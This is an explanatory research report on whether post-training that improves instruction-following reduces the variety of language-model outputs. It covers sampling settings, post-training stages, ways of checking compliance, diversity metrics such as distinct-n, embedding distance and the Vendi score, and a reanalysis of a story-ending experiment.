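# Instruction-following and variety in open-ended text generation: whether they trade off

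## What is the claimed trade-off between compliance and variety?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer requests. This second stage, called post-training, turns the base model into the kind of assistant most people use. Researchers widely report that post-training makes a model better at following instructions but also makes its answers more alike, so that five requests for a short story may produce five versions of the same story. The claimed trade-off is that a model must lose some variety to follow instructions more reliably.

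The claim matters most for open-ended generation, meaning writing tasks with many acceptable answers, such as finishing a story. A model that always ends a story the same way misses other good endings. When a task has only one right answer, as a sum does, variety among the answers is mostly error.

### How a model samples text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a random draw picks one, and the calculation starts again with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its steps, which Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, take as the starting point for their work on variety:

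p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so small differences in them compound. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 20 steps, the model writes the same 20-token ending in about 12% of draws. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the sampler draws a token. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to sum to one. If a model gives "barked" 60%, "slept" 30% and "sang" 10% as the next word after "The dog", a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. A University of New Mexico guide gives a value around 0.7 as the default in most applications. A related setting, top-p, keeps only the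 most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach some share, such as 95%.

Raising the temperature increases variety, but the added variety is of rather poor quality. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) had people rate stories written at different temperatures, and higher settings made the stories slightly more novel and slightly less coherent. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that raising the temperature of OLMo-7B, an open model, at first produced rarer wording and more novelty, but beyond a point that varied by task, the loss of quality outweighed the gain. Mistral AI, a French model developer, warns in its documentation that models struggle to follow instructions when the temperature is too high.

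So there is a trade-off of sorts between compliance and variety when adjusting the temperature of any single model. It does not follow that a model that follows instructions better must vary less. That claim compares different models, or one model before and after training, and it could be false even though too high a temperature degrades every model's output.

Many leading models no longer let users adjust temperature or top-p freely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove both settings from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide, has no option to turn reasoning off. Anthropic has rejected non-default values of both since Claude Opus 4.7 and recommends steering the model by prompt instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that such values also cause errors with Claude Haiku 5.5, released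 in October. People who want varied text from these models have to ask for it in the prompt, and how well that works depends on how well the model follows instructions.

### What post-training changes

Post-training has up to three stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes them for Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data. The base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text. The later stages use far less data, and each changes the model's probabilities differently.

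Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, which raises the probability of each token in the examples. Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The variety in the examples carries over to the trained model, so if they all take one approach to a kind of request, the model will too.

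Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, measured relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Olmo 3 Think's DPO training used about 200,000 pairs.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as running code against tests. Olmo 3's training used automatic checks on about 105,000 prompts.

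DPO and RL, in their usual forms, score each answer on its own or against one other answer, so the score doesn't drop if the model gives the same good answer every time. Some developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can preserve some of that model's variety, but the RL stage of Olmo 3 had no such penalty.

### Conditions and how to check them

A condition is anything an instruction requires of the output, such as an event, a tone, a word, a length or a format. Compliance is the share of outputs that meet the conditions. Checking whether an output meets a condition is harder than defining compliance, and researchers do it with a program, a trained classifier or another language model.

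Programs can check conditions that only require counting or matching text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test built from 25 types of such condition, including a minimum number of words, a forbidden word, and no commas anywhere. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these conditions. A plain text match can still fail an answer that complies. For example, if an email must end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose check also tries the answer without its bold and italic marks, its first line, its last line, and every combination of these, and passes the answer if any version complies. This passes the email, but it can also pass an answer that is over its word limit, because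 removing a line shortens it.

Compliance scores also depend on whether one counts individual conditions or whole prompts. In November 2023, under IFEval's strict check, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual conditions but met every condition in 76.9% of the prompts.

A model may also score high on such a test because it has trained on the same kinds of condition. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a harder test with new conditions, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. The paper also notes that many conditions people set in practice are hard to verify.

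A classifier can judge conditions that fixed rules can't check, such as whether a story ends in embarrassment, if there is data to train it on. *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) provides short stories with four possible endings each, and questions that each single out one ending. In *Evaluation of Instruction-Following Ability for Large Language Models on Story-Ending Generation*, Hida, Ohmura and Sekiya (2024) turned these questions into instructions and had models write endings to follow them. They replaced the human ending that the question singles out with the model's ending, then gave all four endings to a classifier trained on half of the data. The model's ending counted as compliant if the classifier picked it.

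This check is useful but imprecise. The classifier chooses the right ending only 86.7% of the time when people wrote all four, so even a perfect writer could not expect every ending to pass. An ending can also pass without meeting the condition well, because it only has to suit the question better than three others. However, human raters broadly agreed with the classifier. On a sample of 45 endings, they gave those it passed an average of 4.10 out of 5 for following the instruction, compared with 3.05 for those it rejected. Ratings for fluency and coherence hardly differed between the two groups.

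A language-model judge needs no training data of its own. It reads the instruction and the answer and gives a verdict. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses code to score IFEval and IFBench, but uses a judge for FollowBench because code cannot check that test's conditions on content, situation and style. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a more detailed method in which the judge checks the answer against a rubric written for the task, one requirement at a time.

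Measurements of compliance depend on how well the judge can tell whether a text follows the instruction. When Hida and colleagues tried GPT-4 in place of their classifier, the average human ratings of passed and rejected endings differed by 1.17 points, compared with 1.05 for the classifier and 0.69 for GPT-3.5. They kept the classifier because GPT-4 was expensive, changed with each update and had known biases. No judge can settle whether a text meets some instructions, such as writing in a funny tone, because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, the standard itself is unclear.

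All these checks look at one answer at a time. A model that returned the same compliant ending on every draw would score 100%.

### Two kinds of variety

One story from the Possible Stories data shows what such a score leaves out. Kate is with her new friend Jan, who snorts with laughter until soda comes out of her nose. One instruction is to write what happens next if both girls found the joke funny, and another is to write what happens if Jan is very self-conscious. In the human endings, the girls laugh together in the first case and Jan's whole face turns red in the second.

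The four sentences are the shared context, the text that all the compared outputs continue. Within-instruction variety is how much repeated outputs differ when both the context and the instruction stay fixed. To measure it, one would ask ten times for the ending in which both girls are amused. Outputs can differ even under such a narrow condition. In the examples that Hida and colleagues print, Llama 3 8B has soda spray from Kate's nose too, and GPT-3.5 has both girls spill their snacks. Across-instruction variety is how much outputs differ when the context stays fixed and the instruction changes. To measure it, one would ask ten different questions about the same four sentences and take one ending for each.

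A model can show high variety across different instructions but low variety across repeated draws on the same one. For example, a model with exactly one ending for each instruction would give ten different endings to ten instructions, but the same ending every time if given one instruction ten times. A model that ignores the instruction and picks at random from a large stock of endings would look varied on both tests. High variety across instructions is therefore evidence that a model responds to them only if it exceeds the variety that chance produces within one instruction.

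Ashida and Sugawara's data suits the across-instruction test because each story has four possible endings, and the condition in the question determines which one is right. They started with five-sentence stories and paid online workers to write alternatives to the last sentence. From the six to eight alternatives for each story, they chose three, preferring a fairly diverse set, and kept the original ending as the fourth. Workers then wrote questions that only one of the four endings answered correctly, and three other workers checked each question. The result is 4,533 questions on 1,313 stories. For just over half of the stories, three or four of the endings are the right answer to at least one question.

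### Two intuitions

The argument for a trade-off is that training for reliability penalises failures, and the surest way to avoid failing is to repeat answers that work. Such training would therefore concentrate a model on a few safe answers. Reports of this narrowing, usually called diversity collapse, are common. Karouzos and colleagues open by stating that post-trained models produce less varied outputs than their base models. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) makes the same contrast for creative writing, describing instruction-tuned models as compliant but repetitive.

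Attempts to undo the narrowing seem to confirm the trade-off. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that a model trained further on creative writing to widen its range lost its ability to follow instructions. The remedy is to add back part of the difference in weights between the instruction-tuned model and its base model. The proportion must be chosen carefully to recover compliance without losing the new variety. OpenAI's guide describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than the company's earlier models, and warns that it may use recurring phrases across sessions. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because stock phrases are a lesser fault than stock plots and the guide gives no counts.

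The opposing intuition is that following instructions increases variety. A model that ignores the instruction will write whatever ending the four preceding sentences make most likely, whether it is told that Jan is amused or self-conscious. Following the instruction moves it away from that ending. Hida and colleagues reason this way when they say that different instructions ought to produce different endings, and they score the models on that separately from compliance.

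Their examples also show the limits of this point. FLAN-T5-xxl, an older model, answered the question about the amused girls with "Jan would have to clean up the soda", and the question about self-consciousness with "Jan would have snorted less". The classifier rejected both answers, but a measure of variety would still count them as different.

Geng and colleagues take the argument for instructions furthest. They argue that variety need not come from the spread of token probabilities, because a capable model can list distinct options on request and a random number from outside the model can be used to choose among them. They accept that diversity has appeared to fall as models improve, but deny that it has to.

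Both intuitions could be true of the same model, because the worry about safe answers is mainly about repeated responses to one instruction, while the argument from ignored conditions is about how responses differ when the instruction changes. A fall in variety during post-training also does not show that compliance caused it, since the same stages teach the model a style, habits and the tastes of whoever wrote or ranked the examples.

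### Who needs varied text

Writers who use a model for ideas may need either kind of variety. Variety within an instruction matters when a writer repeatedly asks for another version of the same thing. A writer who asks for a sad ending and then a comic one needs variety across instructions, and gets nothing from a model that keeps returning to the same plot.

People who make synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models, are in a similar position on a much larger scale. They can use thousands of different prompts, but the effort is wasted if the outputs don't vary too.

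Some methods draw many answers to a single question and keep the best or the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues argue that diversity collapse undermines these methods. If all sixteen attempts at a problem make the same mistake, they use sixteen times as much computation as one attempt and find nothing more. They also warn of more uniform output on creative and value-laden tasks, where the people affected may not notice the loss. Someone who asks a model once for a story, or for a view on a contested question, sees only one answer and cannot tell that thousands of others received much the same.

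## How is variety measured among texts that share a beginning?

To measure variety, researchers ask a model for, say, 16 endings to the same story, score how much they differ, and average the scores over many stories. Scoring is the hard part because two endings can differ in words, events or tone, and no measure responds equally to all three.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) separate variety of form (how a text says something) from variety of content (what it says). They had people write answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of answers includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" Another includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull." The wording varies in both sets, but every answer in the second conveys that little happened.

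### Counting words

The simplest measures count repeated words. An n-gram is a run of n words, and distinct-n is the proportion of different n-grams in a set of outputs:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The endings "The girls laughed" and "The girls cried" contain six words, four of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.67. They contain four pairs of adjacent words, three of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.75.

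Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because a long text reuses common words such as "the" however inventive it is. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psycholinguists had met this problem decades earlier, when they applied the same ratio to children's speech and found that it dropped as a child said more. Their remedy is the expectation-adjusted distinct score, or EAD:

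EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws from a vocabulary where all tokens are equally likely. For example, 10,000 draws from a vocabulary of 30,000 would give about 8,500 different tokens.

Liu and colleagues had people rate the variety of responses from ten dialogue systems, then compared the two scores with the ratings. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 for the first score to 0.62 for the second on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. Ten systems is a small sample for such a test.

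The correction also does almost nothing for small sets of short texts. Ten endings of 15 tokens contain 150 tokens, which gives an EAD denominator of 149.6, so EAD and distinct-1 are nearly equal. A model that writes endings twice as long as another's can still score lower for that reason alone. Comparing equal amounts of text is a more direct remedy. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) does this by drawing 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's output before counting.

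Self-BLEU compares outputs in pairs using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of one text's n-grams also occur in another. A lower Self-BLEU means more variety. Tu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Diverse Story Continuations with Controllable Semantics*, compute BLEU between all pairs of continuations of each story, average over the pairs, and then average over the stories.

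Averaging the differences between continuations within each story first, and then across stories, measures only how much alternative endings to the same story differ. If all the continuations were pooled first, most pairs would come from different stories, and the score would mainly reflect differences in subject, such as between a story about earbuds and one about a phone.

Tu and colleagues were already measuring variety across instructions. Their examples show that some conditions change the content much more than others. For the earbuds story, their model answered requests for nine and for ten tokens with the same sentence, "i was able to buy a new pair", and when asked for eleven it added only "of shoes". Conditions on the verb produced sentences as different as "i felt very disappointed" and "i ran back to the store".

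All these measures miss paraphrase. "The girls burst out laughing" and "Both friends giggled" have no word in common and describe the same event.

### Comparing meanings

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, as embeddings of unrelated texts roughly are. For K outputs with embeddings e₁ to e_K, the mean pairwise distance is one minus the average similarity:

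D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Karouzos and colleagues use this distance as their main measure, with 16 outputs per prompt. Scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same encoder and formula. Guo and colleagues divide the distance by two so that it cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.2 on their scale is 0.4 without the division. Encoders also differ. Hida and colleagues score story endings by dissimilarity under an encoder called LaBSE, which puts their scores on yet another scale.

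Embedding distance can miss a reversal of the plot. An ending in which Jan laughs at the spilled soda and one in which she refuses to laugh have the same people, object and setting, and an encoder may place them close together. A different kind of model, an inference classifier, can pick up such reversals. It reads two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average over both orders of the pair, and call the result s. The score for the set is then

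D = 1 − average of s over all pairs

This score is near 0 when the outputs all imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they tend to contradict one another.

But a contradiction is not always an interesting difference. "Jan wore a red coat" contradicts "Jan wore a blue coat" even if the two stories have the same plot. Classifiers of this kind also learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare longer outputs sentence by sentence, pairing first with first, second with second. One extra sentence near the start of a story misaligns every later pair. They also could not tell whether contradictions among a model's answers on contested topics came from a real range of views or from incoherence.

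Some researchers compare plots directly. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, propose the Sui Generis score, which estimates how unlikely a plot element is to appear in alternative storylines a model generates. They found that stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3, two older models, often consisted of elements that recurred across generations. Another method represents each plot as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into another.

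### The Vendi score

An average distance such as 0.34 is hard to interpret as an amount of variety. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) offer a measure in more natural units, the effective number of different texts in the set.

The idea comes from ecology. A forest with four equally common species has an effective number of four, and a forest with four species in which one makes up nearly all the trees has an effective number only slightly above one. Ecologists get this figure by taking the entropy of the species' shares, which is a measure of how evenly they are spread, and raising e to that power. Texts do not come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from their similarities. They put the similarity of every pair of n texts into an n × n table K, with 1 for each text compared with itself, and divide the table by n. They then compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which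 play the part of the species' shares because they are never negative and add up to 1:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If two texts have a similarity of 0.6, dividing their similarity table by two gives the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). The eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which reflects what the texts have in common, and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which reflects how they differ. The entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50, so the two texts count as e^0.50 ≈ 1.65 effective texts. They would count as one if they were identical and as two if their similarity were zero.

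The Vendi score can also differ between sets of texts that have the same average similarity between pairs. Suppose each set has four endings, each ending is happy or sad, and Jan either stays or leaves. Two endings have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0 if they match on neither. In the first set, Jan stays in two happy endings and leaves in two sad ones. The second set has one ending for each of the four combinations. The average similarity between pairs is one third in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 2.83 for the second.

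Any fault in the similarity measure carries over to the Vendi score. Karouzos and colleagues compute the score from the same embeddings as their mean distance, and they warn that agreement between the two is therefore expected, not independent confirmation. The score also grows with the number of outputs. If every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.8, the score is about 2.7 for 16 outputs and about 4.1 for 100, while the mean distance is 0.2 in both cases.

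*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to common and rare items. Imagine 100 endings, of which 50 are copies of one text and the other 50 are entirely unlike it and each other. The standard score is about 14. The score of infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, is 2. As the order approaches zero, the score approaches 51, the number of different endings. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring variety and infinite order for detecting duplicates. For someone who picks endings from a long list, 51 is probably more useful. Someone who asks only once or twice will usually get the repeated ending, so the score of 2 describes their experience better.

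### What a shared beginning does to the scores

Endings to one story usually mention the same characters, objects and events, so they resemble one another even when their plots differ. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle private information, gives an idea of the size of this effect. A language model wrote its 160 scenarios, and the paper compares them with the same encoder that Karouzos and colleagues use. The average similarity was 0.39 for scenarios from different sectors (a mean distance of 0.61) and 0.66 for scenarios from the same sector (a mean distance of 0.34). Part of the gap comes from the sector's name, which was in every text the encoder read, but endings to one story share more than a label.

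One precaution is to score only the endings, since the shared sentences would add the same material to every text. The endings still have names and events in common. A raw distance of 0.34 could mean that the model is repetitive or that the story allows few endings, and only a comparison with sets of texts of known variety can show which.

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, ran such a comparison. Their aim was to measure tension in fiction. At points throughout a story, they had a model predict the ending 100 times from the text so far, and they counted how many predictions missed what really happened. That method would fail if the 100 endings were near-copies of each other, so they asked two language-model judges to rate the variety of each set from 1 to 5. They gave the judges artificial sets too:

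| Set of 100 endings | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One ending copied 100 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 copies and 50 real endings | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 100 real endings to one story | 3.20 | 3.93 |
| 100 endings from different stories | 4.79 | 4.20 |

The ratings of the real endings are hard to interpret without the artificial sets for comparison. Both judges rate the real endings well above copies and below endings from different stories, as expected for varied endings to one story. But DeepSeek rates them as less varied relative to the anchors, 58% of the way from the lowest to the highest, compared with 92% for Gemini. Gemini's rating of 3.93 for the real endings is barely below its rating for endings from unrelated stories.

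The judges agreed much more closely on comparisons. DeepSeek gave an average variety score of 3.04 to sets of endings for *New Yorker* stories and 2.98 to sets for stories by leading language models, and Gemini gave 3.92 to both. The predictions missed the true ending more often for the *New Yorker* stories (0.765) than for the models' stories (0.630). So two sets of endings can be equally varied and still differ in how often they match a particular ending.

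Endings that several people wrote for the same story are a better standard for a model's variety than endings from different stories, most of which would make no sense after the shared beginning. The Possible Stories data has four endings per story. Endings from different stories are still useful for showing how high a variety score can go.

Across-instruction variety should also be compared with the variety among repeated outputs for a single instruction. Friedman and Dieng prove that if several groups of equal size have nothing in common, their Vendi score for all the texts together is the number of groups multiplied by the geometric mean of the groups' own scores. Suppose a model writes ten endings to one story for each of four instructions, and each group of ten scores 1.5. If endings for different instructions were completely dissimilar, the 40 endings together would score 6. If the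 model wrote the same ten endings for every instruction, they would score 1.5. Dividing the combined score by 1.5 therefore gives an effective number of instructions, between one and four, that lead to different endings. Shared names and events will keep this number below four even for a model that follows every instruction.

### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant made sets of texts with known variety to find out which measures respond to content. They showed a worker the first four sentences of a story and asked for five endings as different as possible. The same worker then chose one ending and rephrased it five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in content. Tevet and Berant did the same for replies to online comments and completions of three-word prompts, with 200 sets for each task, and tested how well each measure distinguished the two kinds of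 set.

| Rank correlation with content variety | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human rating of the whole set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With two classes of equal size, a measure that separated them perfectly would reach only about 0.87 if it gave no two sets the same score. Human ratings of story endings were therefore close to perfect, and the embedding measure was only a little lower. With the best cut-off, the embedding measure put 90% of the sets in the right class, compared with 77% for distinct-n and 95% for human ratings.

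These results favour embeddings over word counts for measuring variety in story endings, although the test was rather easy. It compared sets of endings that people had made as different as they could with sets of deliberate paraphrases. Two language models usually differ much less in variety, so a measure that passes this test may still rank them wrongly. The encoders date from around 2019, and newer ones may do better.

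In a second test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of models from 2019 and checked how closely each measure tracked it. The ranking reversed, and for story endings distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.76, human ratings at 0.69 and the same embedding measure at 0.65. They concluded that temperature mainly changes the form of a text. A study that measures variety only by distinct-n could therefore report that a higher temperature restores variety when people would notice little change in content.

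Human ratings also have weaknesses. In pilot experiments, people gave low variety ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one answer first, then to ignore quality when rating variety. People also found it difficult to rate sets of more than ten answers, so human ratings are unsuitable for a set of 100 endings unless raters see samples of it.

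Measures can also give conflicting results because they measure different things. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs (2026)* gives the example of "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man", which are close in syntax but far apart in meaning. The paper argues that anyone measuring diversity must first name the kind of difference that matters, and it proposes scoring each text from 0 to 1 on that feature. For story endings, the feature might be whether the friends stay friends. In the models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, variety of wording often rose during post-training while variety of meaning fell, so whether those models lost variety depends on the measure.

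### Bad text that looks varied

None of these measures reflects the quality of a text. Tevet and Berant give endings to a story in which John smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, four of five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings included "It turned out to be a mechanic" and "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The second set is more varied by almost any measure, but hardly any of the added variety is usable. Guo and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model with random weights could produce strings of tokens with high lexical diversity and no practical value.

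Failure to follow instructions can raise the scores in the same way. Suppose two models each have to write ten endings in which the girls laugh together. One complies every time. The other complies six times, and in each of the other four endings Jan instead goes home, goes to hospital, goes to the moon or falls asleep. The second model will probably have the higher within-instruction variety. If post-training then removed those four failures, variety would appear to fall, even though users who wanted the girls to laugh would have lost nothing.

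Quality-gated diversity deals with this by counting only the outputs that pass a quality threshold. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute the mean embedding distance over all outputs and again over only the correct ones. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the variety came from errors. For story endings, the gate would be a compliance check, perhaps combined with a coherence check.

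Measuring variety only among outputs that pass a gate can distort the results. The better model usually has more passing outputs. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base model in that study got about 8.5 of 16 answers right and the post-trained models about 15. The Vendi score rises with the size of the set, so a fair comparison draws equal numbers of passing outputs from each model. Prompts on which a model passes fewer than twice have no pairs to compare. If researchers drop these prompts separately for each model, the weaker model's score will come only from the prompts that were easiest for it. Comparing the models only on prompts where both pass at least twice avoids that mismatch. A judge that fails unusual but compliant endings will also make every model look more uniform than it is.

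### What a comparison has to report

A claim that one model writes more varied endings than another needs at least the following:

- Which kind of variety it concerns, within one instruction or across several. Guo and colleagues use the term "across-input diversity" for outputs to entirely different inputs, so a similar name is no guarantee that the context was fixed.
- The number of outputs per context and the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers of their base model recommend 1.0. Matched settings and recommended settings are both defensible, but they can give different results.
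- One score for wording and one for meaning, with the encoder named, computed on the endings alone and with their average length.
- The compliance rate, and the variety scores both before and after removing the outputs that fail.
- Scores from the same measure for identical copies, for endings to different stories and, if available, for human endings to the same story. A claim about variety across instructions also needs the score for repeated outputs to one instruction.
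- The uncertainty over contexts. A hundred endings to one story still say little about other stories. Sui and colleagues handle this for their tension scores by comparing two methods on the same 32 prompts and recomputing the difference on 10,000 random resamples of those prompts. Where the resulting interval includes zero, they report that they detected no difference, which is a weaker statement than that none exists.

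## Do models that follow conditions better write more varied story endings?

The closest test is the story-ending experiment that Hida and colleagues ran in 2024. Among their nine models, those that followed instructions better tended to write endings that differed more when the instruction changed. But that pattern depends heavily on one very weak model, and it reverses among the four most compliant ones. All nine models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Tests with other kinds of conditions suggest that the result is so mixed because how much a text changes depends on what the condition demands, as well as on how reliably the model meets it.

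### The 2024 experiment

In one of the stories that Ashida and Sugawara used for Possible Stories, Cindy plants vegetables, knows that hungry groundhogs live nearby and puts up a short fence. The story has four possible endings: the groundhogs climb over and eat the seedlings, something else eats the vegetables, Cindy puts spikes on the fence and they work, or no groundhog gets in and she has a good harvest. The harvest ending is the answer to the question "What would be the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops?"

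Hida and colleagues gave a model the four-sentence context and such a question, and asked for a one-sentence ending of at most ten words that could serve as the answer. Their classifier, a DeBERTa language model that they had trained on 1,690 other Possible Stories questions, then had to pick the model's ending over the three remaining human ones. The resulting measure of compliance is the IFSM, short for instruction-following score from the machine reading comprehension model:

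IFSM = questions on which DeBERTa picks the model's ending / all questions

The test had 333 questions on roughly 100 stories. Picking at random would give a score of 0.25.

For variety, they compared endings eᵢ and eⱼ that a model wrote for the same context under different instructions, using embeddings from the encoder LaBSE:

Dissimilarity = 1 − cos(LaBSE(eᵢ), LaBSE(eⱼ))

The score for a model is the average over all such pairs, so it measures across-instruction variety.

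| Model | IFSM | Dissimilarity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.399 | 0.427 | 10.3 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.576 | 0.564 | 7.8 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.660 | 0.608 | 7.8 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.684 | 0.568 | 8.9 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 0.753 | 0.596 | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.891 | 0.538 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.891 | 0.603 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.867 | 0.669 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.858 | 0.629 | 13.1 |
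| Human endings | 0.868 | 0.720 | 15.1 |

The newer models' endings followed the conditions as well as the human endings did, but they were less varied. Hida and colleagues noted this gap and left it for later work.

The paper does not correlate compliance with dissimilarity, so the correlations below are this report's own calculations from the paper's table. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The last column uses the paper's dissimilarities from a second encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

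| Models included | Correlation (LaBSE) | Correlation (MiniLM) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| All except FLAN-T5-small | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| The four with an IFSM above 0.85 | −0.74 | −0.84 |

Most of the positive correlation comes from FLAN-T5-small, which is last on both scores by a wide margin. Even with that model included, the correlation of 0.73 is imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.94 if the nine models were independent, but they aren't, because five are different sizes of FLAN-T5.

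The negative correlation among the top four models is even weaker evidence. Their IFSM scores differ by at most 0.033, or 11 endings out of 333, and two equally compliant models could easily differ by that much by chance.

Comparing some pairs of models is more informative than the correlations. Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B have the same compliance, but their dissimilarities differ by 0.065. FLAN-T5-large fails about a third of its instructions and Llama 2 7B about a ninth, yet their dissimilarities are almost equal. Among the FLAN-T5 models, compliance rises with every increase in size, while dissimilarity rises from small to large and then levels off. Perhaps a model that barely responds to instructions gains variety by learning to respond, and further improvements in compliance add little.

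### Why the table settles little

The experiment took one ending per instruction, so it can't show how much a model's endings vary when the instruction stays the same. Suppose two models both have a dissimilarity of 0.60, but repeated endings to a single instruction are 0.55 apart for one model and 0.20 apart for the other. The table would show the models as equal, even though nearly all of the first model's variety is random and most of the second's comes from changing the instruction. The amount of random variety may also have differed between the nine models, because Hida and colleagues ran each with its default sampling settings.

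The dissimilarity score also counts endings that don't follow the instruction. These lower the score if the model writes the same obvious ending every time, and raise it if they are off topic in different ways. Some failures are subtle, as in a story where Anna gets into her school's gymnastics team and the model has to say what could happen if her teammates were mean. One model answered that she "persevered with her teammates' support", which contradicts the condition.

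A model could comply fully without writing a different ending for every question. Ashida and Sugawara's counts imply that about a fifth of the pairs of questions on the same story have the same right answer. For those pairs, a model that follows both instructions well should write two similar endings, which lowers its variety score.

The human score of 0.720 is a demanding standard for a different reason. Ashida and Sugawara asked three or four people per story to write two endings each, and encouraged them to be as creative as possible, even if the endings were less realistic. To decide which endings to keep, they compared six possible sets for each of ten stories, ranked by embedding similarity, and settled on the second most diverse. One person writing four endings in a row might well have scored lower, because the human endings came from several writers and were selected with the same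 kind of measure that Hida and colleagues later applied.

Length is another problem. Hida and colleagues set the ten-word limit because a longer ending can include more of what the instruction requires, but the models did not always keep to it. The average length ranged from 7.8 words for three of the FLAN-T5 models to 17.3 for Mistral-7B. The IFSM does not check whether endings meet this limit, although it is also a condition.

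Across the nine models, length correlates with the IFSM at 0.61 (again calculated from the published figures), so compliance may appear to improve partly because the endings get longer. Among the top four models, length correlates with dissimilarity at −0.97, meaning that models with longer endings produced more similar ones. Longer endings have more room to mention the same people and objects, which would bring their embeddings closer together. That could explain the whole reversal among the top four, although four models are too few to establish it. The human endings were long, at an average of 15.1, but they were also the most varied.

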